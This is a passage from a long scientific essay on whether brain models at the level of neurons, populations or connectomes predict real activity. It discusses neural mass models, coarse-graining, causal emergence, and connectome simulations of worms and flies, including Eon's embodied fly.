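We can't tell from the published numbers whether the Digital Brain or a linear model predicts better, because the Digital Brain received a correction at every image, while a linear model forecasts each image without seeing it. A fair comparison would stop the corrections after 300 of the 400 images and have both models predict the rest. It should also include artificial neural networks, which researchers can train on scans from thousands of people. If these networks predicted best, it would show that prediction doesn't require simulated neurons,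 but we still wouldn't know how neurons produce the signal.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A model can forecast brain activity well but fail to predict the effect of an intervention. A linear model fitted to resting scans has no parameter for a receptor or a cell type, so it cannot predict the effect of a drug that blocks a particular receptor. It may still predict the effects of gentle stimulation. *Delayed closed-loop neurostimulation for the treatment of pathological brain rhythms* used a linear approximation to design stimulation for simulated brain rhythms, and the method worked on a realistic nonlinear model that stayed near a steady state. The paper warns that the approximation may fail if activity is chaotic or can switch between two stable states. Epileptic seizures probably involve such a switch, which is why the Virtual Epileptic Patient uses nonlinear population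 models.

The greatest advantage of neuron-level models should be that they let researchers change one type of cell or connection at a time. Lu and colleagues made a start by cutting the simulated connections from the primary visual cortex to the two main visual pathways. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, the correlation between simulated activity and the scan fell from 0.493 to 0.408. Cutting connections to motor areas had little effect on this correlation.

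But the scan came from a person whose visual pathways were intact, so a worse match to it shows only that the connections matter in the model. To test whether the model correctly predicts what happens when a person loses those connections, Lu and colleagues would need scans of patients with the corresponding damage.

The rat-cortex model of Markram and colleagues correctly predicted the effect of lowering the calcium around real slices, but these were small pieces of tissue in a dish. A good test for a whole human brain would be to fit a neuron-level model, a population model and a linear model to the same person's resting scan, then publish their predictions of how the person's EEG will respond to a magnetic pulse, first awake and then under propofol. The linear model might well do best for a weak pulse in the awake brain. To predict the change under propofol, a model must represent the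 drug's effect on inhibitory synapses, and the neuron-level model would have to beat a population model that also includes those synapses.

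## What is lost when neurons are averaged

A population model could correctly predict how a patient's EEG responds to a magnetic pulse and still leave out most of what the neurons are doing. Supporters of these models say the averages keep what matters. Whether they do depends first on how independent the neurons are.

### Independent and correlated neurons

In a population of 100,000 neurons, each with a 5% chance of firing in a short time bin, an average of 5,000 fire. If the neurons fire independently, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 69 neurons, or 1.4% of the mean. A model that replaced the whole population with the constant 5% would be nearly right at every moment.

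Now suppose that the firing of each pair of neurons has a correlation of only 0.01. For $N$ neurons with firing probability $p$ and pairwise correlation $c$, the standard deviation divided by the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}\left[\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)c\right]}$$

which comes to 44%. The number of active neurons now typically varies between about 2,800 and 7,200. Adding more neurons barely helps, because only the $1/N$ term shrinks.

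Such a weak correlation is hard to detect between any two cells, but it dominates the averages of large groups. If all pairs among 2,000 neurons have a correlation of 0.01 and we split the neurons into two groups of 1,000, the two group averages have a correlation of 0.91. This helps explain why Senk and colleagues found weakly correlated spikes alongside highly coherent electrical signals in the spiking model that EBRAINS describes.

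Averages are still useful when neurons are correlated, and there would be hardly any EEG signal without those correlations. But a population model of correlated neurons has to predict their shared fluctuations as well as their mean activity, and an error in predicting those fluctuations, like the covariance error described earlier, does not average out.

### Mass models against the networks they represent

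Deschle, Gossn and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Neural Mass Models*, compared two neural mass models with a simulated network of 10,000 LIF neurons. They varied the density of the random connections and the share of neurons that were excitatory. Both mass models have the form

$$\left[\tau_m\frac{d}{dt}+1\right]\left[\tau_s\frac{d}{dt}+1\right]V = J$$

where $V$ is the average voltage, $\tau_m$ = 20 milliseconds is the time constant of the membrane, $\tau_s$ = 5 milliseconds is that of the synapses, and $J$ is the input from spikes. The current through a synapse depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. The conventional model uses a constant average voltage to calculate this current, while the modified one uses the average at each moment.

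Deschle and colleagues gave the mass models the spikes that the network had actually produced. This made the test easier, because the models had to predict only the average voltage and not when neurons would fire. The models still failed for most settings.

| State of the network | Share of excitatory neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsynchronised | Below about 70% | Average voltage changes too slowly in both models; the conventional one does better |
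| Slow synchronised rhythm | About 70 to 85% | Best match, especially where the rhythm first appears |
| Fast synchronised rhythm | Higher | Poor match in both frequency and timing |

The models' frequency spectra differed significantly from the network's except in a small area around the onset of the slow rhythm. Outside that area, Deschle and colleagues found errors that were "qualitative and largely unpredictable". They mapped these errors across all settings instead of giving one overall figure. The results were much the same when they averaged only the excitatory neurons, which contribute most to EEG.

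The equation smooths its input, which is part of the problem. A rhythm of 5 cycles a second keeps 84% of its strength, but one of 50 cycles keeps only 8%. Real membranes also smooth their input, but each spike resets the voltage abruptly, and neither mass model has a term for the reset. In this network, a reset lowers a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts. Ignoring other effects, resets would lower the average voltage by about 1 millivolt if neurons fired 5 times a second and by about 10 millivolts if they fired 50 times. When many neurons fire together, their resets also add fast voltage swings that the models leave out.

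Deschle and colleagues find the good match near the onset of synchrony somewhat encouraging, because other researchers think the resting brain operates near such a transition. The cortex's mix of cells is also close to the favourable range. But where the transition occurs also depends on synaptic strengths and outside input, so we can't tell from the mix alone which state a real cortex is in.

These results count against two models of one family. The exact equations of Montbrió and colleagues do include a term for the reset, and they match the spiking network they were derived from in the limit of infinitely many neurons. *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* extends them to synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. It adds two averages for each population, the resources available at the synapses and the fraction of them that each spike uses. Averaging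 can therefore preserve a network's dynamics, but a modeller has to show this for each network.

### Why rate equations misjudge sudden changes

A simple rate equation assumes that after a change in input, the firing rate $r$ moves smoothly towards its new steady value $F$:

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F$$

In a large population of the LIF neurons described earlier, each neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. Each receives an input of 16 millivolts, so it fires 18 times a second, and the neurons are at different points in their cycles. The input then jumps to 20 millivolts, which eventually raises the rate to 36 spikes a second. With the same time constant, the rate equation predicts a gradual rise, reaching 29 spikes a second after 20 milliseconds.

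The actual population reacts at once. A neuron's voltage climbs at a rate proportional to the gap between its input and its present voltage. At the threshold, that gap has grown from 1 millivolt to 5, so neurons cross the threshold five times as fast and the population rate jumps from 18 to 90. The rate falls to 48 after 5 milliseconds, because the neurons that were close to the threshold have already fired, and to about 23 just before 28 milliseconds. Then the first neurons to fire reach the threshold again, and the rate jumps back to 90. In real tissue, noise and differences between cells gradually smooth out these bursts.

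The rate equation gets the final value right and the first 30 milliseconds badly wrong, because the current rate is not enough to predict the next one. We also need to know how many neurons have just fired. Schwalger, Deger and Gerstner (2016), in *Towards a theory of cortical columns*, include this information. For a very large population, their approach gives the expected rate as

$$\bar A(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} \lambda(t\,|\,\hat t)\,S(t\,|\,\hat t)\,A(\hat t)\,d\hat t$$

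Here $A(\hat t)$ is the population's firing rate at an earlier time $\hat t$, $S$ is the fraction of neurons firing then that have not fired since, and $\lambda$ is their current tendency to fire. Neurons that have just fired have a low $\lambda$, so the equation produces the sharp peak and the dip that follows.

Real populations are also small. A column of rodent cortex that processes touch from one whisker has about 1,700 pyramidal cells in its upper layers but only about 100 fast-spiking inhibitory cells. If the cells fire independently at 10 spikes a second, 100 cells produce 10 spikes in 10 milliseconds, give or take 3, while 1,700 cells produce 170, give or take 13. The theory therefore corrects the expected rate for the finite number of neurons and draws the actual number of spikes at random. This matters most when a population has two stable states, because chance fluctuations can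 switch a small population between them. Noise-free equations for an infinite population don't reproduce these switches.

Schwalger and colleagues tested the theory on a model column with about 80,000 neurons in eight populations. When two layers received a brief input imitating a signal from the thalamus, the theory produced population activity with the same statistics as the neuron-level simulation. They also report a large speed-up.

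The resulting model is more complicated and has its own approximations. The program must store each population's recent activity instead of one or two numbers. A full description would also track each neuron's adaptation and the state of its synapses, and Bossard and colleagues warn that such descriptions grow quickly. Schwalger and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a neuron's tendency to fire depends only on its last spike and the past activity of the populations. They also replace random connections with weaker connections between all neurons, so every cell in a population receives the same input. The theory can predict how many cells will fire, such as 12 of 100 inhibitory cells, but it can't identify which ones.

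### One extra spike

The effects of one extra spike in the human-hemisphere model of Pronold and colleagues spread almost as fast as the conduction delays allow. A researcher can detect this by running the simulation twice with identical input, adding one spike to the second run, and looking for the first differences between the runs.

One spike can have a large effect because each neuron has thousands of targets, even though a spike from an excitatory neuron typically raises a target's voltage by only 0.1 millivolts and the threshold is 25 millivolts above rest. Suppose that a spike reaches 12,000 neurons and that one in 2,000 of these is close enough to the threshold for the extra 0.1 millivolts to make it fire. That gives six changed spikes, which change 36 more, and so on. After seven steps, the number of changed spikes would exceed the roughly 100,000 neurons in one of the model's columns.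 With the model's average delay of 1.5 milliseconds between nearby excitatory cells, this takes about 10 milliseconds. Signals between areas travel at 3.5 metres per second, so a fibre 10 centimetres long adds 29 milliseconds.

If one spike changes everything, that is at least as much a problem for neuron-level models as for averaged ones. Synapses in this model never fail, whereas real ones often do, and each failure is a disturbance about as large as a missing spike at one target. Two runs of the same real brain would therefore soon produce different spike trains, and no simulation could match them for long. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer to the problem of chaos, that the brain works despite its own noise, applies here too.

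Some experiments with model networks support this argument. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, adding very little noise noticeably shifted spike times but hardly affected how accurately researchers could reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes. Thirty times as much noise drastically changed the pattern of activity but increased the reconstruction error only modestly. The spikes were largely interchangeable because different sets of neurons could represent the same stimulus.

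A plain average would not necessarily have done as well, because reconstructing a stimulus requires weighting each neuron's spikes according to what that neuron responds to. An irregular spike train also isn't necessarily noise around an average rate. The output neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow deterministic rules, yet their spikes look random, differ from trial to trial, and are almost uncorrelated between neurons.

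Experiments on animals also show that individual spikes can matter. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* cites work in which one to three spikes from a single neuron triggered activity in the surrounding turtle cortex. In rats and mice, stimulating one cell has affected network activity and, in Houweling and Brecht's experiment, behaviour. A population model with realistic fluctuations might predict how often a small disturbance sets off a large response, but it cannot identify which neuron will trigger one.

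The timing of spikes can also be very reliable. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief, millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes often varied as little as mathematically possible. For instance, if a neuron averages 0.3 spikes per touch, the variance must be at least 0.21, a minimum reached only if it never fires more than once per touch. Random firing at the same average rate would give a variance of 0.3.

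Averaging over neurons doesn't necessarily destroy this kind of timing. If many cells respond to a touch within the same few milliseconds, their average also has a sharp peak. Averaging over 20-millisecond time bins would blur that peak. The spread of one extra spike is therefore a good argument against trying to predict every spike, but not against modelling fast timing.

### Coarse-graining recorded neurons

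Modellers usually decide in advance which neurons to average. In *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) instead grouped neurons by how strongly their recorded activity was correlated. They recorded 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse for 40 minutes while it ran along a virtual corridor, and marked each neuron as active or silent 30 times a second. They paired the two most strongly correlated neurons, then the most correlated two of those remaining, and so on until they had used all the neurons. They then added the activity within each pair, which halved the number of variables, and repeated the procedure on the pairs to get clusters of 4, 8 and eventually 256 neurons.

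The variance of a cluster's activity would grow in proportion to its size $K$ if the neurons were independent, and as $K^2$ if they were perfectly correlated. In this mouse it grew as $K^{1.4}$. A cluster of 256 neurons therefore had about 2,400 times the variance of one neuron, compared with 256 times for independent neurons and 65,536 times for perfectly correlated ones. The standard deviation of its activity was about three times what independent neurons would produce.

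As clusters grew, the distribution of their activity approached a fixed shape, with a much longer tail of high activity than the bell curve expected from averaging weakly related quantities. A population model that adds bell-shaped noise to a mean rate would get these fluctuations wrong.

Physicists see similar patterns in materials at a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. They study these materials with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small details and tracks how the description changes. Near a critical point, materials with very different atoms end up with the same large-scale description. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of neurons. If so, most cellular details would stop mattering at large scales, which would support the use of population models.

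*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review by Meshulam and William Bialek, reports that other researchers later found similar scaling in sixteen areas of the mouse brain and in animals from worms to macaques. Researchers have since applied the method to whole-brain fMRI, according to *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025).

But neurons that don't interact can produce the same scaling. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated 1,024 neurons driven by ten slowly changing hidden signals, which might represent arousal or head position. The variance grew as $K^{1.37}$, close to the value in the mouse. The scaling appeared with five or more hidden signals, if they affected at least half the neurons. Meshulam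 and Bialek reply that scaling in such models is only approximate, and that hidden signals don't explain why different animals give such similar numbers.

A later study makes the second point less persuasive. About half the neurons in the mouse recording were place cells, which fire when the animal is at particular locations. Meshulam and colleagues had tried and failed to reproduce the scaling with independent place cells. Briguglio, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity*, used 40-metre tracks, where some cells fire at many more locations than others. When the team included these differences, independent cells reproduced the scaling. The measured exponents also changed with the length of track and number of neurons analysed, which should not happen if the activity looks the same at every scale.

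The power laws are therefore weak evidence that the brain is at a critical point or that its large-scale behaviour follows a simple universal law. A population model still has to account for the large fluctuations, whether they come from interactions between neurons or from shared inputs.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made a more ambitious argument for large-scale descriptions in 2013. They argued that a coarse description can have more causal power than the detailed one it summarises, and called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, asks how well we could predict a system's next state if we set its current state ourselves, choosing every possible state equally often. For a system with $n$ states, it is

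$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the average probability of reaching $j$ from all the starting states.

For example, two neurons, A and B, have four possible states: neither fires, only A fires, only B fires, or both fire. Suppose that each of the first three states leads to any of those three with equal probability, while "both" always leads to "both". Each of the first three states provides log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of information about what comes next, and "both" provides 2 bits. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits.

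Merging the first three states into one, called "not both", gives a coarse system with two states. Each state always leads to itself, so the system's effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the detailed one because it leaves out distinctions that only add noise. Hoel has compared this with an error-correcting code, which sends a message more reliably by using only some of the possible signals.

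However, this result depends on how often the system starts in each state. We started it in "both" a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half the time in the coarse one. If we also start it in "both" half the time in the detailed description, and in each of the other three states a sixth of the time, that description's score rises to exactly 1 bit. The coarse description's extra causal power therefore came from changing the starting probabilities. In general, merging states can't add information about the future if those probabilities stay the same.

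Defenders can reply that each level of description has its own natural set of interventions, and that giving every state equal weight is a fair rule at each level. The rule is consistent, but such comparisons are hard to make in a brain. A hundred neurons that are each active or silent have about 10³⁰ possible states. Most of these never occur in a living animal, and nobody can put the neurons into every one to see what follows.

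Causal emergence isn't guaranteed either. If each of the four states led reliably to a different one, the detailed description would score 2 bits, and no description with two states could score more than 1. Whether averages are better by this measure therefore depends on how noisy the neurons are and how the modeller groups them. A coarse description can also score highly and still lose useful information. For example, we can't tell from "not both" whether A or B fired, which would matter if A responded to food and B to a predator.

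### Predicting an average and preserving what neurons encode

Suppose that 500 place cells evenly cover the mouse's corridor. Wherever the mouse stands, 20 of them are active, but which 20 depends on its location. The average activity is then 4% everywhere, and a model could predict it perfectly without containing any information about where the mouse is.

Better grouping can solve the problem. Averages of cells that respond to neighbouring locations still show the mouse's position. Meshulam and colleagues' procedure grouped cells this way without using position data, because cells that respond to nearby places tend to be active together. Clusters of 8 and even 16 neurons still responded to particular parts of the corridor.

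In the first round, a fifth of the cells paired with their nearest neighbour, but the cells in a cluster of 16 were about as far apart as cells chosen at random. Whole-brain models instead average cells that are close together, in regions or voxels, so in the hippocampus they would mix cells that represent different places. Averaging this way would lose less in the part of a rodent's cortex that processes touch, where each whisker has its own column. A column's average can show which whisker touched something, though not everything its neurons encode about the touch.

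Averaging can also hide how neurons affect one another. Burrows (2022), in *Whole Brain Network Dynamics of Epileptic Seizures at Single Cell Resolution*, recorded individual neurons across the brains of larval zebrafish during seizures. The neurons became highly synchronised, but their interactions also became more nonlinear, so the effect of one cell on another depended strongly on what else was happening. When Burrows averaged neighbouring neurons, the nonlinear interactions disappeared. A regional model may still predict where a seizure will spread, which is the aim of the Virtual Epileptic Patient, but it would be a poor guide to which cells to target to stop the seizure.

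Meshulam and Bialek compare coarse-graining to compressing a recording of speech, where an engineer can choose to keep the words intelligible and discard other details. A modeller could choose averages that preserve information about what an animal senses, what it does next, or how the same neurons will behave later. Each choice may lead to a different grouping of neurons, and none of these groupings has to match the regions in a brain scan. Researchers could test a grouping on recordings of a thousand neurons by measuring how much worse the group averages predict the animal's position or next movement than the individual cells do.

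## Whether a wiring diagram determines activity: worms and flies

A model that simulates every neuron keeps detail that averaging would lose, but only if its neurons behave roughly as the real ones do. The large mammalian models are a poor test of this because their builders assigned most of the individual connections at random. The worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are better test cases because researchers have mapped their wiring down to the synapse.

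### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when calcium rises inside them, which is a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at a single neuron in the head and recorded how the others responded. Combining recordings from 113 worms gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

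Under strict statistical criteria, 1,310 pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through other cells. Responses in many other pairs were too variable to classify. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large share of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

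Synapse counts alone are not a fair prediction, because signals also take indirect routes. The team therefore simulated the same stimulation in a model of the whole network. It used synapse counts for the strength of each connection, gene expression to decide whether a connection excites or inhibits, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. For the size of the response across all pairs, however, the fit was very poor. The usual measure is

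$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat y$ the predicted one and $\bar y$ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The model scored below 0.

One possible reason is that synapse counts are a bad guide to connection strength. Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor.

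Another possibility is that signals bypass the synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release. The mutants' responses agreed better with the wiring diagram. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished.

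Fifty-three pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants, so they may communicate only by chemicals released outside synapses. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second. The team thinks 53 is an underestimate, but it is only 4% of the functional connections, and even the mutants fitted the wiring diagram badly, so neuropeptides probably explain only part of the mismatch. The same pair of neurons also responded differently from one trial to the next, which suggests that the worm's internal state matters. Some of the model's assumptions about timing may also be wrong.

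Randi and colleagues then tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts did poorly, the model based on wiring did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. The measured responses did best partly because the best six neurons were chosen to drive the simulation, so the comparison slightly overstates their advantage.

The worms were immobilised, and the added genes had made them sluggish. Before immobilisation they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Their signals may therefore differ from those of healthy animals. Chemicals diffuse quickly across a worm's head because it is tiny, so neuropeptides may be less important as fast signals in a larger brain.

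### What BAAIWorm reproduces

The most complete simulated worm, BAAIWorm, appeared a year later in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024). Zhao, Wang and colleagues connected a model brain of branching neurons, with the known wiring, to a soft body in simulated fluid. The brain responds to the body's surroundings and moves the body. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive target, as real worms do.

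This is a more complete loop than most brain models include. But Zhao and colleagues also used recordings of neural activity to build the brain model, so it doesn't show that wiring alone is enough to determine activity. A realistic path also isn't good evidence that the individual neurons are right, because many patterns of activity could produce it. A stricter test would stimulate the simulated neurons one at a time and compare the responses with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* makes this comparison for a smaller model of a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

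### A fly brain with one free parameter

After the worm results, one might expect a cruder model of a much larger brain to fail completely. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one anyway. They used the neuron-level fly connectome and simulated 127,400 of its roughly 140,000 neurons. All of them are identical LIF neurons with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The synaptic input $g_i$ to neuron $i$ takes the place of $RI$ in the LIF equation given earlier, and it fades between spikes:

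$$\tau_s\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here $\tau_s$ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron $j$ spikes, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then changes $g_i$ by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from $j$ to $i$. The change is positive if $j$ probably releases an excitatory transmitter and negative if it probably releases an inhibitory one.

The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. Solving the equations shows that a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act at once. The 0.275 is the only free parameter, and all the other constants came from earlier experiments and models.

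Shiu and colleagues first simulated feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends the tube it eats with, called the proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's base. The team made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, and MN9 became active in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 became active in only one run out of 100. The result therefore depends on this fly's particular wiring, not just on its mix of strong and weak connections.

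The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four also moved it. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right for 87%. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, since picking 11 types at random would find only one or two.

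Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the proboscis screen, the figure was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising and concerned effects that a regional average would have hidden. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, although the synapse counts suggest that both would, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

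The model fails to reproduce the effect of a type of neuron called Phantom, which extends the proboscis when activated in real flies. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by lifting inhibition. In the model, all neurons are silent until something drives them, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed on Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues left out neuropeptides, the shapes of cells, direct electrical connections between them, neurons that don't spike, internal states such as hunger, and learning.

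The fly and worm results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a cell matters in two well-studied reflexes, and they warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron in the head would respond to each of the others. The fly model might do badly on that test, and the worm model got some of the large responses right. The animals' neurons also differ, since most worm neurons don't fire spikes.

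### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean off dust, and eats. Futurism quoted Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, attributing these behaviours to the emulated brain's own activity. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims.

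The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that moves under simulated physics. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and from the brain to the body.

| Behaviour | What the simulated brain contributes | What the programmers or other software contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a few neurons that set speed and direction | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
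| Grooming | A signal from neurons known to trigger it | The virtual dust, its effect on touch neurons, and the leg movements |
| Feeding | MN9 activity in response to sugar | The food, its effect on taste neurons, and the link from MN9 to the body |
| Vision | Little effect on behaviour so far | A separate model of the fly's visual system |

A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a few of them as controls and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it means the wiring doesn't explain the leg movements, which are the most lifelike part of the video. A system of this kind also falls well short of the standards for a minimal brain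 emulation.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the danger by connecting a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. They write that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the trained network.

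In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says a random network might also make Eon's fly walk, and that nobody can tell until Eon publishes the details. Shiu agrees that the fly is not a full copy and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The criticism applies fully to walking but less to feeding. If Eon shuffled the connections in its model, the legs would presumably still move realistically, because the controllers learned those movements separately. But the fly would probably stop eating, because feeding depends on MN9, and shuffling nearly always prevented sugar from activating it. So the wiring seems to help determine when the fly eats. Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in a model without a body, using a proper control.

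### The male fly map

Eon's fly needs trained controllers partly because its connectome stops at the neck. The circuits that coordinate the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, the Janelia campus, Google and other partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it allows the first synapse-by-synapse comparison of male and female brains.

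An earlier map had also joined the brain and nerve cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2025), Bates, Phelps and colleagues found that the neurons controlling a body part take most of their input from sensory neurons in the same part. A leg's movements therefore depend heavily on local loops, which a model of the brain alone lacks. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), members of Brunton's group report using simulations of the wiring to find a circuit that generates the walking rhythm. This is a more promising way to explain walking than training a controller to imitate it.

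Programmers soon used the male fly map to play video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes that most such demonstrations with available code don't use the connectome for the whole path from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber learned a single track, makes little use of what it sees, and can't play other tracks. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produces the behavior, or training changes the connectome itself. The map is real and very useful, but these games provide almost no evidence about what the wiring can do.

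### Same rhythm, different circuits

A wiring diagram lists synapses but not the electrical properties of the neurons they join. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how much those properties matter in a small circuit in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire one after another to drive movements of the stomach.

They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, in every combination, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits. To decide which circuits worked, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the normal range.

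The working circuits had very little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the team tried, from zero to strong enough to almost completely control the receiving cell. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals. This degeneracy makes the parameters of detailed models hard to determine.

Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons behaved differently. In one circuit, a single neuron fired steadily while the other two stayed silent. In another, the three neurons fired in the wrong order, and a third circuit produced a normal rhythm. Even a wiring diagram that included the exact strength of every synapse would therefore not have been enough to predict the activity.

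These models were simplified, and Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* questioned whether searching a database of models can show how nature builds circuits. Such a search can't show this alone, but measurements support the same conclusion. Goaillard (2009) cites experiments in which the strengths of synapses and membrane currents differed several-fold between individual neurons of the same type.

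If millions of settings fail but hundreds of thousands work, someone building an emulation doesn't need the exact values to get a normal rhythm. But two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently to a drug or a neuromodulator. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring the right response to modulators would rule out some of their working circuits, so a model fitted only to normal activity could still respond wrongly to modulators.

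### How many neurons must one record?

If wiring isn't enough to predict a brain's activity, recordings from some of its neurons might supply the missing information. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a theory of when they can. It uses two artificial networks with the same wiring, a "teacher" that represents the real brain and a "student" whose neurons start with different properties. A computer adjusts those properties until the student reproduces the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons. The recordings are sufficient if the student then also reproduces the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

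*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that networks with the same wiring can do the same task with different activity. Training the student only to perform the teacher's task is therefore often not enough to predict the teacher's activity, but recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity.

Known wiring leaves a model with far fewer unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections, but if the wiring is known and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 numbers remain to be found. Each recorded neuron also receives signals from many unrecorded ones, so a wrong estimate of an unrecorded neuron's properties tends to produce a mismatch with the recordings. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the network. A network in which the neurons' activity mostly rises and falls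 together should need fewer than one with many independent patterns of activity.

The theory assumes that teacher and student follow the same equations, but a real brain might not follow the modeller's equations. Results from the worm suggest that this is a serious problem. Randi and colleagues had recordings from 186 of the 188 neurons in the head, far more than a small subset, yet fitting the connections to their measurements gave poor predictions. They made simplifying assumptions in that fit, so a better model might do well. But recording more neurons won't help if the model leaves out neuropeptides.

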